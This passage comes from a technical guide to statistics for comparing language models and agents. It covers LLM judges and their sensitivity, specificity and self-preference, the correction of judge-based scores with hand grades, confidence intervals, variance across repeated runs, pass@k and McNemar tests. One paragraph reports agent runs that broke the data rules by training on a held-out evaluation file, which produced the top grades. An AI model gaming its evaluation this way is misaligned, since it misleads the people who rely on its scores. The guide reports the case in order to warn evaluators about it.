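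Some provider faults produce no error message. A truncated answer can look like a wrong one, and a model still replies when its effort setting has no effect. The team should check why each answer ended and compare token counts across providers and effort levels. If "low" and "high" use the same number of tokens, the setting probably never reached the model.

### Grading by tests and by people

Automatic tests are the best graders where they can check whether a result is correct. They cost almost nothing to run, they give the same output the same grade each time, and style doesn't affect the grade. Their errors come mostly from flaws in the task, which the checks before the first run should catch.

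People can grade work that no test covers, but they are slow and disagree with each other. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked language researchers which answer they preferred overall in each of 400 pairs, without telling them which models wrote the answers. The two researchers whose grades they kept agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. People usually agree more on a precise question such as "Does the plan include a way to undo the migration?" Graders should see the outputs in random order, without model names or any LLM judge's verdict, because seeing a verdict pulls people's answers toward it. The grading form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended products exist in a catalog, displayed the judge's verdict.

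Grading 40 models on 50 tasks by hand would take more than 330 hours at ten minutes per output, while grading only five finalists would take about 42. Many teams therefore use an LLM judge for the screening, so they need to know how much its errors could change the ranking.

Such errors are common. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on detailed yes-or-no criteria for research and coding tasks, and found substantial noise even among the leading models. Checking many criteria in one request saved money but reduced accuracy, and majority voting helped less with each added verdict. When a judge compares two answers side by side, their order can also affect the result. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, which used older open models as judges, 55.4% of the verdicts named a different winner when the two answers swapped places. Judging each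 output separately against written criteria avoids this.

### How judge errors change the order

Two numbers describe a judge that returns pass or fail. Its sensitivity, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the share of truly successful runs that it passes. Its specificity, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the share of truly failed runs that it fails. Let $p$ be the model's true pass rate. The judge passes a share $\mathrm{Se}$ of the successful runs, which contributes $\mathrm{Se}\cdot p$ to the observed pass rate. It also wrongly passes a share $1-\mathrm{Sp}$ of the failed runs, which contributes $(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)$. The observed pass rate $q$ is the sum:

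$$q = \mathrm{Se}\cdot p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)$$

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for two models $A$ and $B$, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

$$q_A - q_B = (\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)(p_A-p_B)$$

When both are 0.95, a true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.6. The models stay in the same order as long as the judge does better than guessing.

A judge that is more lenient toward one model can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A has a true pass rate of 70% and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 on its outputs. A's observed rate is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 68%. Model B's true rate is 66%, but its failures look more convincing, so the judge's specificity on its outputs is only 0.80. B's observed rate is 0.95 × 0.66 + 0.20 × 0.34, or 69.5%, which puts the weaker model 1.5 points ahead. With these numbers, any specificity below about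 0.84 for B would reverse the order.

Li found such differences when three judges assessed code changes from 35 public coding agents on 250 SWE-bench tasks without seeing the test results. The judges accepted more of the failed changes from stronger agents. Across 20 pairs of successive agent versions, each assessed by all three judges, a judge's errors differed detectably between versions in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement that the test results couldn't confirm. Faulty tests may explain part of the pattern, since a change that fails its tests is more likely to be correct if it comes from a strong agent. On customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalized a procedural habit that the official grading ignored.

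A judge can also be harsher on the better model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small open models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen. Both judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so a team that relied on them would have been confident that Qwen was better.

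### Correcting the score with hand grades

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true pass rate:

$$p = \frac{q+\mathrm{Sp}-1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

This formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. To use it, the team grades a sample of outputs by hand and counts how often the judge agrees on the passes and on the failures. In the example, it corrects A's 68% back to 70% and B's 69.5% back to 66%.

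The correction costs precision, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance. With $n$ judged outputs, and a separate hand-graded sample with $m_1$ passes and $m_0$ failures, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Sp}(1-\mathrm{Sp})}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{Se}(1-\mathrm{Se})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1)^2}$$

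The denominator is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so dividing by it enlarges the numerator along with its sampling error. For model A, with 50 judged outputs and 40 hand-graded ones (28 passes and 12 failures), the correction raises the standard error from 6.6 points to 8.3. For model B, whose judge is less accurate, the corrected standard error is about 10.6 points. The correction restores the right order on average, but with errors this large the team can't confirm a gap of 4 points.

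The 40 hand grades alone would give a standard error for A of 7.2 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. The correction helps when the judge can grade thousands of further outputs. The same 40 hand grades would then bring the standard error down to about 4 points, but a set of 50 tasks can't supply that many independent outputs. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited judged outputs, a judge with sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 and an observed pass rate of 30% needs about 200 hand-graded examples for an interval ten points wide. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. None was accurate enough there for the correction to beat human grades alone, though one judge was on an easier benchmark.

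Specificity is especially hard to estimate for strong models, because a model that passes 90% of 50 tasks leaves only five failures to estimate it from. For one catalog, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

Estimating the judge's error rates once and applying them to every model saves labor, and it works if the judge's errors depend only on whether an output is right, as Lee and colleagues assume. It fails when the errors also differ between models, which is when the judge may rank the models wrongly. If the team applies A's error rates to B's observed 69.5%, B's corrected score is 71.7%, and its false lead grows from 1.5 points to 1.7. In Fiedler's biology test with one of the judges, a shared correction turned an observed deficit of 12.7 points into one of 33. In Li's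 coding data, reusing error rates from the old version of an agent raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Each model therefore needs its own hand-graded sample. The simplest correction for a model is to grade a random sample of its outputs by hand, subtract the judge's pass rate on that sample from the human pass rate, and add the difference to the judge's pass rate on all the outputs. Fiedler found that a refined version of this method behaved most consistently, although its intervals still missed the true value in most of the biology comparisons. The judge can also add little precision. When Li compared two versions of an agent using 80 hand-graded tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval by only 5%.

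For a few dozen tasks, it makes sense to use the judge to screen out the clearly weak models, then grade the close contenders entirely by hand. Before dropping a model near the cutoff, the team should hand-grade some of its outputs in case the judge is unusually harsh on it. If there isn't time to grade everything, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known probabilities. The team can then sample more heavily where the judge's verdicts on two models differ, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Checking only those tasks would miss the ones where the judge wrongly gave both models the same verdict.

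### Judges that favor their own answers

A judge model may favor its own answers or those of other models from the same developer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers. To separate bias from quality, they compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the other seven models' rankings of the same answer. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

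Hiding the models' names doesn't solve this, because the rankings above were already blind. Revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places, and removing the written criteria made almost no difference. The judges also ranked longer answers higher, by about 1.3 places for an answer twice as long.

A model judge can favor its own output even when the grading criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges read programs and predict whether each would pass particular tests, then checked the predictions against the real results. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own program as for an unrelated model's. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its ratio compares small numbers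 of errors. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Awuni and colleagues found that judges also favored answers from other models in their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dispute the usual explanation of self-preference. A model that got a question wrong is often a poor judge of answers to that question, whoever wrote them. The researchers repeated four earlier studies, replacing the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and the judge often voted for that answer too. On average, this effect accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost their statistical significance.

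For a team choosing a model, the inflated score matters more than its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A judge that misses the kinds of mistakes it makes itself will overrate its own answers, even if it isn't biased toward them. If the judge can't identify the right answer, a reference answer or a more capable judge can help, but hiding names or disguising the style can't. Asking a narrow question may also remove the problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge only had to match recommended titles to catalog entries, and it was no more lenient toward a model from its own developer than toward the others.

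With 40 candidates, the team will rarely find a strong judge unrelated to all of them. A panel of judges from several developers is the usual substitute, and Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five reduced the bias without removing it. The same panel should grade every candidate. If the team excludes the Claude judge only when grading Claude models, the panel for those models may be stricter or more lenient than the panel for the other models. It's better to grade all the saved outputs with the full panel, then recompute the ranking with each judge left out in turn. If a model's place among the finalists depends on the judge from its own developer, people should grade its outputs before it advances.

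## How far a single score can be trusted

A score of 35 out of 50 has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, even when the tasks are sound, the conditions fair and the grades correct. The same calculation shows how much extra runs or tasks would reduce that error.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0, and let $p$ be the model's true ability. On a randomly drawn task, the result is 1 with probability $p$, which is $1-p$ above the average, and 0 with probability $1-p$, which is $p$ below it. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is therefore

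$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Adding up $n$ independent results multiplies the variance by $n$, and dividing the total by $n$ to get a score divides it by $n^2$. The standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The team doesn't know $p$, so it uses the measured score instead. For 35 passes out of 50, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 50} = 0.065$, or 6.5 points. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

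This formula is only for pass/fail grades. With partial credit, the team should calculate the standard error from the actual spread of the grades $s_i$ around their mean $\bar{s}$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

Miller points out that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 used the pass/fail formula even for partial-credit scores, which tends to make their intervals too wide.

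### Intervals for small sets and high scores

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, here from 57% to 83%. It relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that the scores a model might get form a symmetrical bell curve around its true ability. This is only roughly true on a small set, and it fails badly near 0 or 100%. A model with a true ability of 95% has an 8% chance of passing all 50 tasks. If it does, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval containing only 100%. With 47 to 49 passes, the interval extends above 100%.

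The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For each possible ability $p$, it uses the standard error that a model of that ability would have, and includes $p$ if the measured score $\hat{p}$ is within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with $z = 1.96$, gives the two ends of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

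For a score of 35 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from about 56% to 81%. Its center is a little below 70% because the formula shifts the center toward 50%.

| Passes out of 50 | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36% to 64% | 37% to 63% |
| 35 | 57% to 83% | 56% to 81% |
| 45 | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| 48 | 91% to 101% | 87% to 99% |
| 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

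A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same numbers. It starts by treating every ability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ passes in $n$ tasks, the updated probabilities, called the posterior, follow a Beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$. For 35 passes in 50 tasks this is Beta(36, 16), and its middle 95% also runs from about 56% to 81%. Given the starting assumption, the team can say the true ability is in this range with 95% probability. The Python library SciPy calculates both kinds of interval in a line or two of code.

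Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated evals. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the basis for the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true abilities at random between 0 and 100%. For each ability, they generated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often an interval contained the true value. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. The Wilson and Beta intervals came close to 95% at every size.

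The popular bootstrap method also did badly. It draws many new samples from the measured results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If a model passes every task, every new sample is perfect too, so the interval again has no width.

The shortfall can be larger for a strong model. If a model's true rate is 90% and it is tested on 50 tasks, an exact calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 97% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Wilson interval's coverage is usually within 2.5 points of the target but drops to 89% in the worst case, when a true rate of 95% is measured on 11 items. For partial-credit scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends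 a logit-t interval, which is calculated on the log-odds scale and converted back, so it stays between 0 and 100%.

### Related tasks

All these intervals assume that the tasks are independent, so they are too narrow if near-duplicates remain in the set. Miller recommends a clustered standard error for groups of related tasks. In a slightly simplified form, it adds up the deviations from the average within each group and squares each total:

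$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\left(\sum_{i\in g}(s_i-\bar{s})\right)^{2}}$$

The inner sum covers the tasks $i$ in group $g$, and a task unrelated to any other forms its own group. If a group's results tend to fall on the same side of the average, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If they vary independently, the deviations partly cancel, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has the same grade-school math problems in ten languages.

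The correction is unreliable on a small set. Suppose ten of the 50 tasks come from one database migration, and a model with a true ability of 70% always passes or fails them together, while the other 40 tasks are independent. The true standard error is 10.8 points, compared with 6.5 if all 50 tasks were independent. But the correction has to estimate the effect of related tasks from a single group. At an overall score of 70%, it gives a standard error of 8.6 points if the model passed the ten tasks and 14.8 if it failed them.

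Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals with clustered standard errors also missed the true value too often on small sets. The only method that worked at every size was a Bayesian model in which each group has its own pass rate, and they published code for it. With a few dozen tasks, it's easier to remove near-duplicate tasks beforehand.

### Differences between tasks and chance within a task

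A model that scores 70% on 50 tasks, with one run per task, might always pass the same 35 and fail the other 15, or it might have a 70% chance of passing each task. Repeating the same tasks would tell the team nothing new in the first case, but would greatly improve its estimate in the second.

Most models are somewhere in between. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of passing task $i$ in any one run. The variance of a single result, $p(1-p)$, is the sum of two parts. The between-task variance is the variance of the $p_i$, which reflects that some tasks are harder for the model than others. The within-task variance is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, and it comes from chance in the runs. Averaging $K$ runs of each task divides only the second part by $K$:

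$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{between}+\frac{\text{within}}{K}\right)$$

Suppose the between-task variance is 0.13 and the within-task variance is 0.08, which add up to 0.21, or 0.7 × 0.3. On 50 tasks the standard error is then:

| Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 points |
| 2 | 5.8 points |
| 3 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 5.4 points |
| 10 | 5.3 points |
| Unlimited | 5.1 points |

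Using five times as many runs reduces the error by about a sixth, but no number of runs can bring it below 5.1 points, because the remaining error comes from having only 50 tasks.

The team can estimate both parts from repeated runs. Suppose a model runs each of 50 tasks $K = 3$ times. It passes 29 tasks every time, fails nine every time, passes six twice and passes six once, so its score is 70%. The within-task variance is the average of $\frac{K}{K-1}\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$ over the tasks, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of runs that passed task $i$. Each of the 12 tasks with mixed results contributes 1/3 and the others contribute nothing, so the average is 0.08. The variance of the 50 task averages is 0.16. Subtracting the part due to run-to-run chance, 0.08/3, leaves a between-task variance of 0.13.

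The team can calculate the standard error without separating the two parts by averaging the runs of each task and applying the partial-credit formula to the 50 averages, which gives 5.7 points. A common mistake is to treat the 150 runs as 150 independent tasks, which understates the standard error at 3.7 points. Three runs of one task share its difficulty, so they carry less information than runs of three different tasks.

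*SkillBuffBench* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, correctly averages the three runs of each of its four tasks before bootstrapping over the tasks, because the tasks are the main source of variation. But four tasks are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval.

### How much identical runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues made the most detailed measurement of how much agents' scores vary by chance. They ran each of 12 configurations (three open models, two harnesses and two temperature settings) ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. A configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation of its ten scores was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

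These figures are for 500 tasks. The standard deviation between repeated passes through the same $n$ tasks is $\sqrt{\text{within}/n}$, so on 50 tasks it would be about three times as large, or 2 to 6 points. Solving the formula for the within-task variance gives about 0.06 for Devstral 2 in nano-agent, a minimal harness, and 0.11 for DeepSWE in the R2E-Gym harness, so the 0.08 in the example is realistic. With that value, the number of tasks a model solves typically differs by about three between two passes through the same 50 tasks.

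Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this noise. The model should then always pick its most likely next token, but rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can change which token that is. In all six combinations of model and harness, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the developer's recommended setting. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found that the variation persists at temperature 0, and noted that most providers' interfaces don't let users fix the random seed, the number that determines the random draws.

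A tiny difference early in a run can decide the outcome. In one task, a Qwen model at temperature 0 had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. Two of its runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the class in one run and to check the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the second it searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

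Lowering the temperature can also change the quantity the team is trying to measure. DeepSWE in nano-agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and only 20.4% at 0. Miller shows that lowering the temperature can even increase the error. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. The between-task variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 100% and the between-task variance triples to 1/4. This added variance replaces noise that the team could have averaged away by rerunning the tasks, and rerunning them doesn't reduce it.

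The spread between repeated passes leaves out the error from the choice of tasks, because every pass uses the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes evals that report only this spread. The spread is the right measure only if the team cares about exactly those tasks. If the 50 tasks are reports that the company has to produce every month, the standard error is $\sqrt{\text{within}/(nK)}$, which is 4.0 points for one run per task and 1.8 for five. A team that wants to predict performance on new work also has to include the between-task variance.

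### Whether to buy runs or write tasks

For a single model's score, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs. In the example, five runs on each of 50 tasks give a standard error of 5.4 points. One run on each of 72 tasks gives the same standard error with 72 runs per model instead of 250. For 40 models at $1 a run, this saves about $7,100 in runs, or $320 for each of the 22 extra tasks. Adding tasks is therefore cheaper if the team can write and check each one for less than that. One run on each of 81 tasks is as precise as unlimited runs on 50.

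Repeating runs helps more when the model passes many of the tasks only some of the time. In an example from Miller, where the chances of passing are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, two runs per task reduce the variance of the average score by a third and four reduce it by half. Real tasks are often ones that a model almost always passes or almost always fails. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model with the noisiest runs. Treating the runs as independent tasks made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been.

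The models in that study wrote each program in one reply, at a temperature of 0.3. Agents that take dozens of steps probably vary more. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of configurations finished a task in some runs but not others, with a range of 18% to 72% across tasks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore advises measuring this variation locally instead of relying on a figure from another model or task set.

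Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the most economical number of runs per task. When a team tests several models, each repeat has to be paid for once per model, so the formula becomes

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{within}}{\text{between}}\times\frac{\text{cost of writing a task}}{\text{cost of running every model on it once}}}$$

Suppose a task costs $300 to write and check, and running one model on it once costs $1. With 40 models, it is best to run each model about twice per task. With five finalists, the best number rises to about six, because repeating a task across all the models costs $5 instead of $40. If a run costs $20, a screening of 40 models should use one run per task and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks.

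Even then, running a few of the models two or three times is worthwhile. A single run per task can't separate the two kinds of variance or show which tasks give inconsistent results. Zhou and colleagues consider this a better reason to repeat runs than the small gain in precision. Repeats also help more when the team compares two models on the same tasks, because much of the difference in task difficulty then cancels out.

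### Fifty-two runs on one task

A team can also go to the other extreme and run a single task many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and asked them to improve it. Each agent could run up to 40 experiments. The researchers graded the final program by its AUC on a million flights that the agents had never seen. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

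One study tested three harnesses with two open models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. The pairings' average grades ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456. That spread of 0.0095 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing, which was 0.0107. Grading error was about a twentieth of this run-to-run variation, so nearly all of the variation came from differences in the work being graded. When two harnesses were compared on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

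Real differences between models showed up with enough runs. One of the original models scored 0.0091 lower on average than a larger model from the same family, a difference of about seven standard errors. But if each were run only once, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on a labeled file meant only for evaluation. The seven highest-graded runs were among them, and excluding all ten lowered the best grade from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A team should therefore read the work behind an unusually good result before trusting the grade.

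More runs also couldn't show how well the programs would work on other data. The unseen flights were from 2006, the same year as the file the agents used to check their progress. When the researchers tested the finished programs on 2007 flights, only a third of the average improvement remained.

This result doesn't mean that a team with 50 tasks needs 52 runs of each, because much of the random variation between runs averages out across 50 tasks. With a single task, all of it affects the score. The study can't show how a pairing would do on other tasks, a limitation stated in the paper. It is most relevant to a team that wants an agent for one recurring job.

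### At least one success, or success every time

When a team runs each task several times, it can summarize the results in three ways. The ordinary score is the average chance that one attempt succeeds, also called pass@1. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all $k$ succeed is pass^k. If a model passed $c$ of its $m$ runs on a task, the estimates for that task are

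$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{pass}^{k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $m$ runs. The team then averages each estimate over the tasks. In the earlier example with three runs per task, the model passed 29 of the 50 tasks every time and another 12 at least once. Its pass@1 is 70%, its pass@3 is 82% and its pass^3 is 58%.

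On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. All three scores describe the same configuration, so a table that gives pass@5 for one model and pass@1 for another can't be used to compare the two models.

The right metric depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If a test suite can reliably identify a correct result, the team can make up to $k$ attempts, at up to $k$ times the cost, and keep one that works. Pass@k measures how often this would succeed. If nobody checks the output before it reaches a customer, pass^k is the better guide. For work that an engineer reviews and redoes when necessary, pass@1 is usually enough.

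Neither pass@k nor pass^k can be calculated from the ordinary score. If DeepSWE had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 would be 0.5%. The measured values are much closer together because DeepSWE solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Estimating either one takes at least $k$ runs of every task.

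## Telling models apart: paired comparisons, many comparisons and tiers

Much of the error in a model's score on 50 tasks comes from the choice of tasks. If two models take the same tasks and that choice raises or lowers both scores together, the shared part of the error cancels in the difference between the scores. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the models on each task instead of only on their totals.

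### The standard error of a difference

Suppose model A passes 35 of 50 tasks and model B passes 30, with these results task by task:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 26 | 9 |
| A fails | 4 | 11 |

If the models had taken separate sets of 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}$, or 9.5 percentage points. For a paired comparison, let $d_i$ be A's grade on task $i$ minus B's. Here it is 1 on nine tasks, −1 on four and 0 on the rest. The standard error of the average difference $\bar{d}$ is

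$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

which gives 7.1 points. The 95% interval for A's lead of 10 points therefore runs from about −4 to 24. Miller also gives a version for a team that has only the two standard errors and the correlation $\rho$ between the models' grades:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

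In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.45. Pairing helps more when the same tasks tend to be hard for both models, and it requires no extra runs.

Repeated runs also help a paired comparison more than a single score. With a within-task variance of 0.08 for each model, as in the earlier example, five runs per task would reduce the standard error of this difference from 7.1 points to 4.9. That is a reduction of nearly a third, compared with about a sixth for a single score. The most economical number of runs per task is therefore higher for paired comparisons. If each task costs $300 and each run costs $1, it rises from two to about four for 40 models, and from six to about ten for five finalists.

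### Testing two models with wins and losses

On pass/fail tasks, the 26 that both models passed and the 11 that both failed don't show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 13. If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that 13 tosses would come out at least as lopsided as 9 to 4, in either direction:

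$$p = 2\sum_{k=9}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = \frac{2\times 1093}{8192} \approx 0.27$$

Equal models would produce a split like this more than a quarter of the time. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant when $p$ is below 0.05. Even a split of five tasks to none misses that threshold, with a $p$ of 0.06.

| Tasks won only by A and only by B | Lead on 50 tasks | p-value |
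|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 10 points | 0.06 |
| 9 and 4 | 10 points | 0.27 |
| 6 and 0 | 12 points | 0.03 |
| 8 and 1 | 14 points | 0.04 |
| 10 and 3 | 14 points | 0.09 |
| 11 and 2 | 18 points | 0.02 |
| 15 and 5 | 20 points | 0.04 |

The same lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the two models disagree. A table of total scores doesn't show how often they disagree, so readers can't run a paired test from it alone.

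*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that runs this exact test when the models disagree on fewer than 25 tasks, and an approximation otherwise. For partial credit, or averages over several runs, the library offers a sign-flip test. It takes the difference between the models' scores on each task, reverses the sign of some of the differences at random, and recalculates the average, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

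### Overlapping intervals

Many published tables show a confidence interval for each score, and readers often treat two models as tied if their intervals overlap. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, builds its top tier this way, calling a model statistically indistinguishable from the leader if the model's score reaches the lower end of the leader's interval.

This rule is too generous to the trailing models. Suppose A passes 40 of 50 tasks and B passes 32, with nine tasks passed only by A and one only by B. The Wilson intervals run from 67% to 89% for A and from 50% to 76% for B, so they overlap by nine points, yet McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.02. Pairing explains only part of this discrepancy. Even if two equally precise scores came from separate tasks, intervals that just touched would correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, because both scores are unlikely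 to be off by their full margins in opposite directions.

A large p-value doesn't prove a tie either. On a small set, it usually means there is too little data to decide. In the comparison of 35 passes with 30, the interval for the difference includes zero but also includes a lead of 20 points. To call two models equivalent, the team should choose the largest gap it would ignore, say 5 points, and check that the whole interval is within that margin. With a standard error of 7 points, no result on 50 tasks could pass this check.

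Larger sets can also fail to separate the top models. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models on recognizing what a user wants. On 500 examples from one dataset, McNemar's test found no significant difference between any two of the top five models, with p-values from 0.14 to 0.34 across the ten pairs.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

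The team can work out before it starts whether its set is large enough. It has to choose the smallest true gap $\delta$ that matters and the power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if that gap exists. It also needs an estimate of $D$, the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two models passes. For one run per task, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(D-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

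For a 5% significance level, the squared factor is 7.85 at 80% power and 10.5 at 90%. The number of tasks needed is then roughly:

| Models disagree on | 5-point gap, 80% power | 5-point gap, 90% power | 10-point gap, 80% power | 10-point gap, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of tasks | 460 | 620 | 110 | 150 |
| 25% of tasks | 780 | 1,040 | 190 | 250 |
| 35% of tasks | 1,090 | 1,460 | 270 | 360 |

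The exact test needs somewhat more tasks. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, so almost no team that writes its own tasks will have enough to detect a 5-point difference reliably. With 50 tasks and 25% disagreement, the exact test detects a true 10-point gap only about one time in five. Its power reaches 80% only when the gap is nearly 20 points.

Running each question more times can partly make up for having too few questions. In Miller's example of 198 questions, where scores on the same question vary a lot between runs, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest gap detectable at 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

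A comparison that can't reach significance can still help a team choose between two models. In the case with 50 tasks and a true 10-point gap, the better model gets the higher score about 90% of the time. With a 5-point gap, this falls to about 70%, and some of the other results are exact ties. If the models cost the same, a team that must pick one can reasonably take the one with the higher score, but it shouldn't report that it has shown that model to be better.

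### What very small benchmarks can rank

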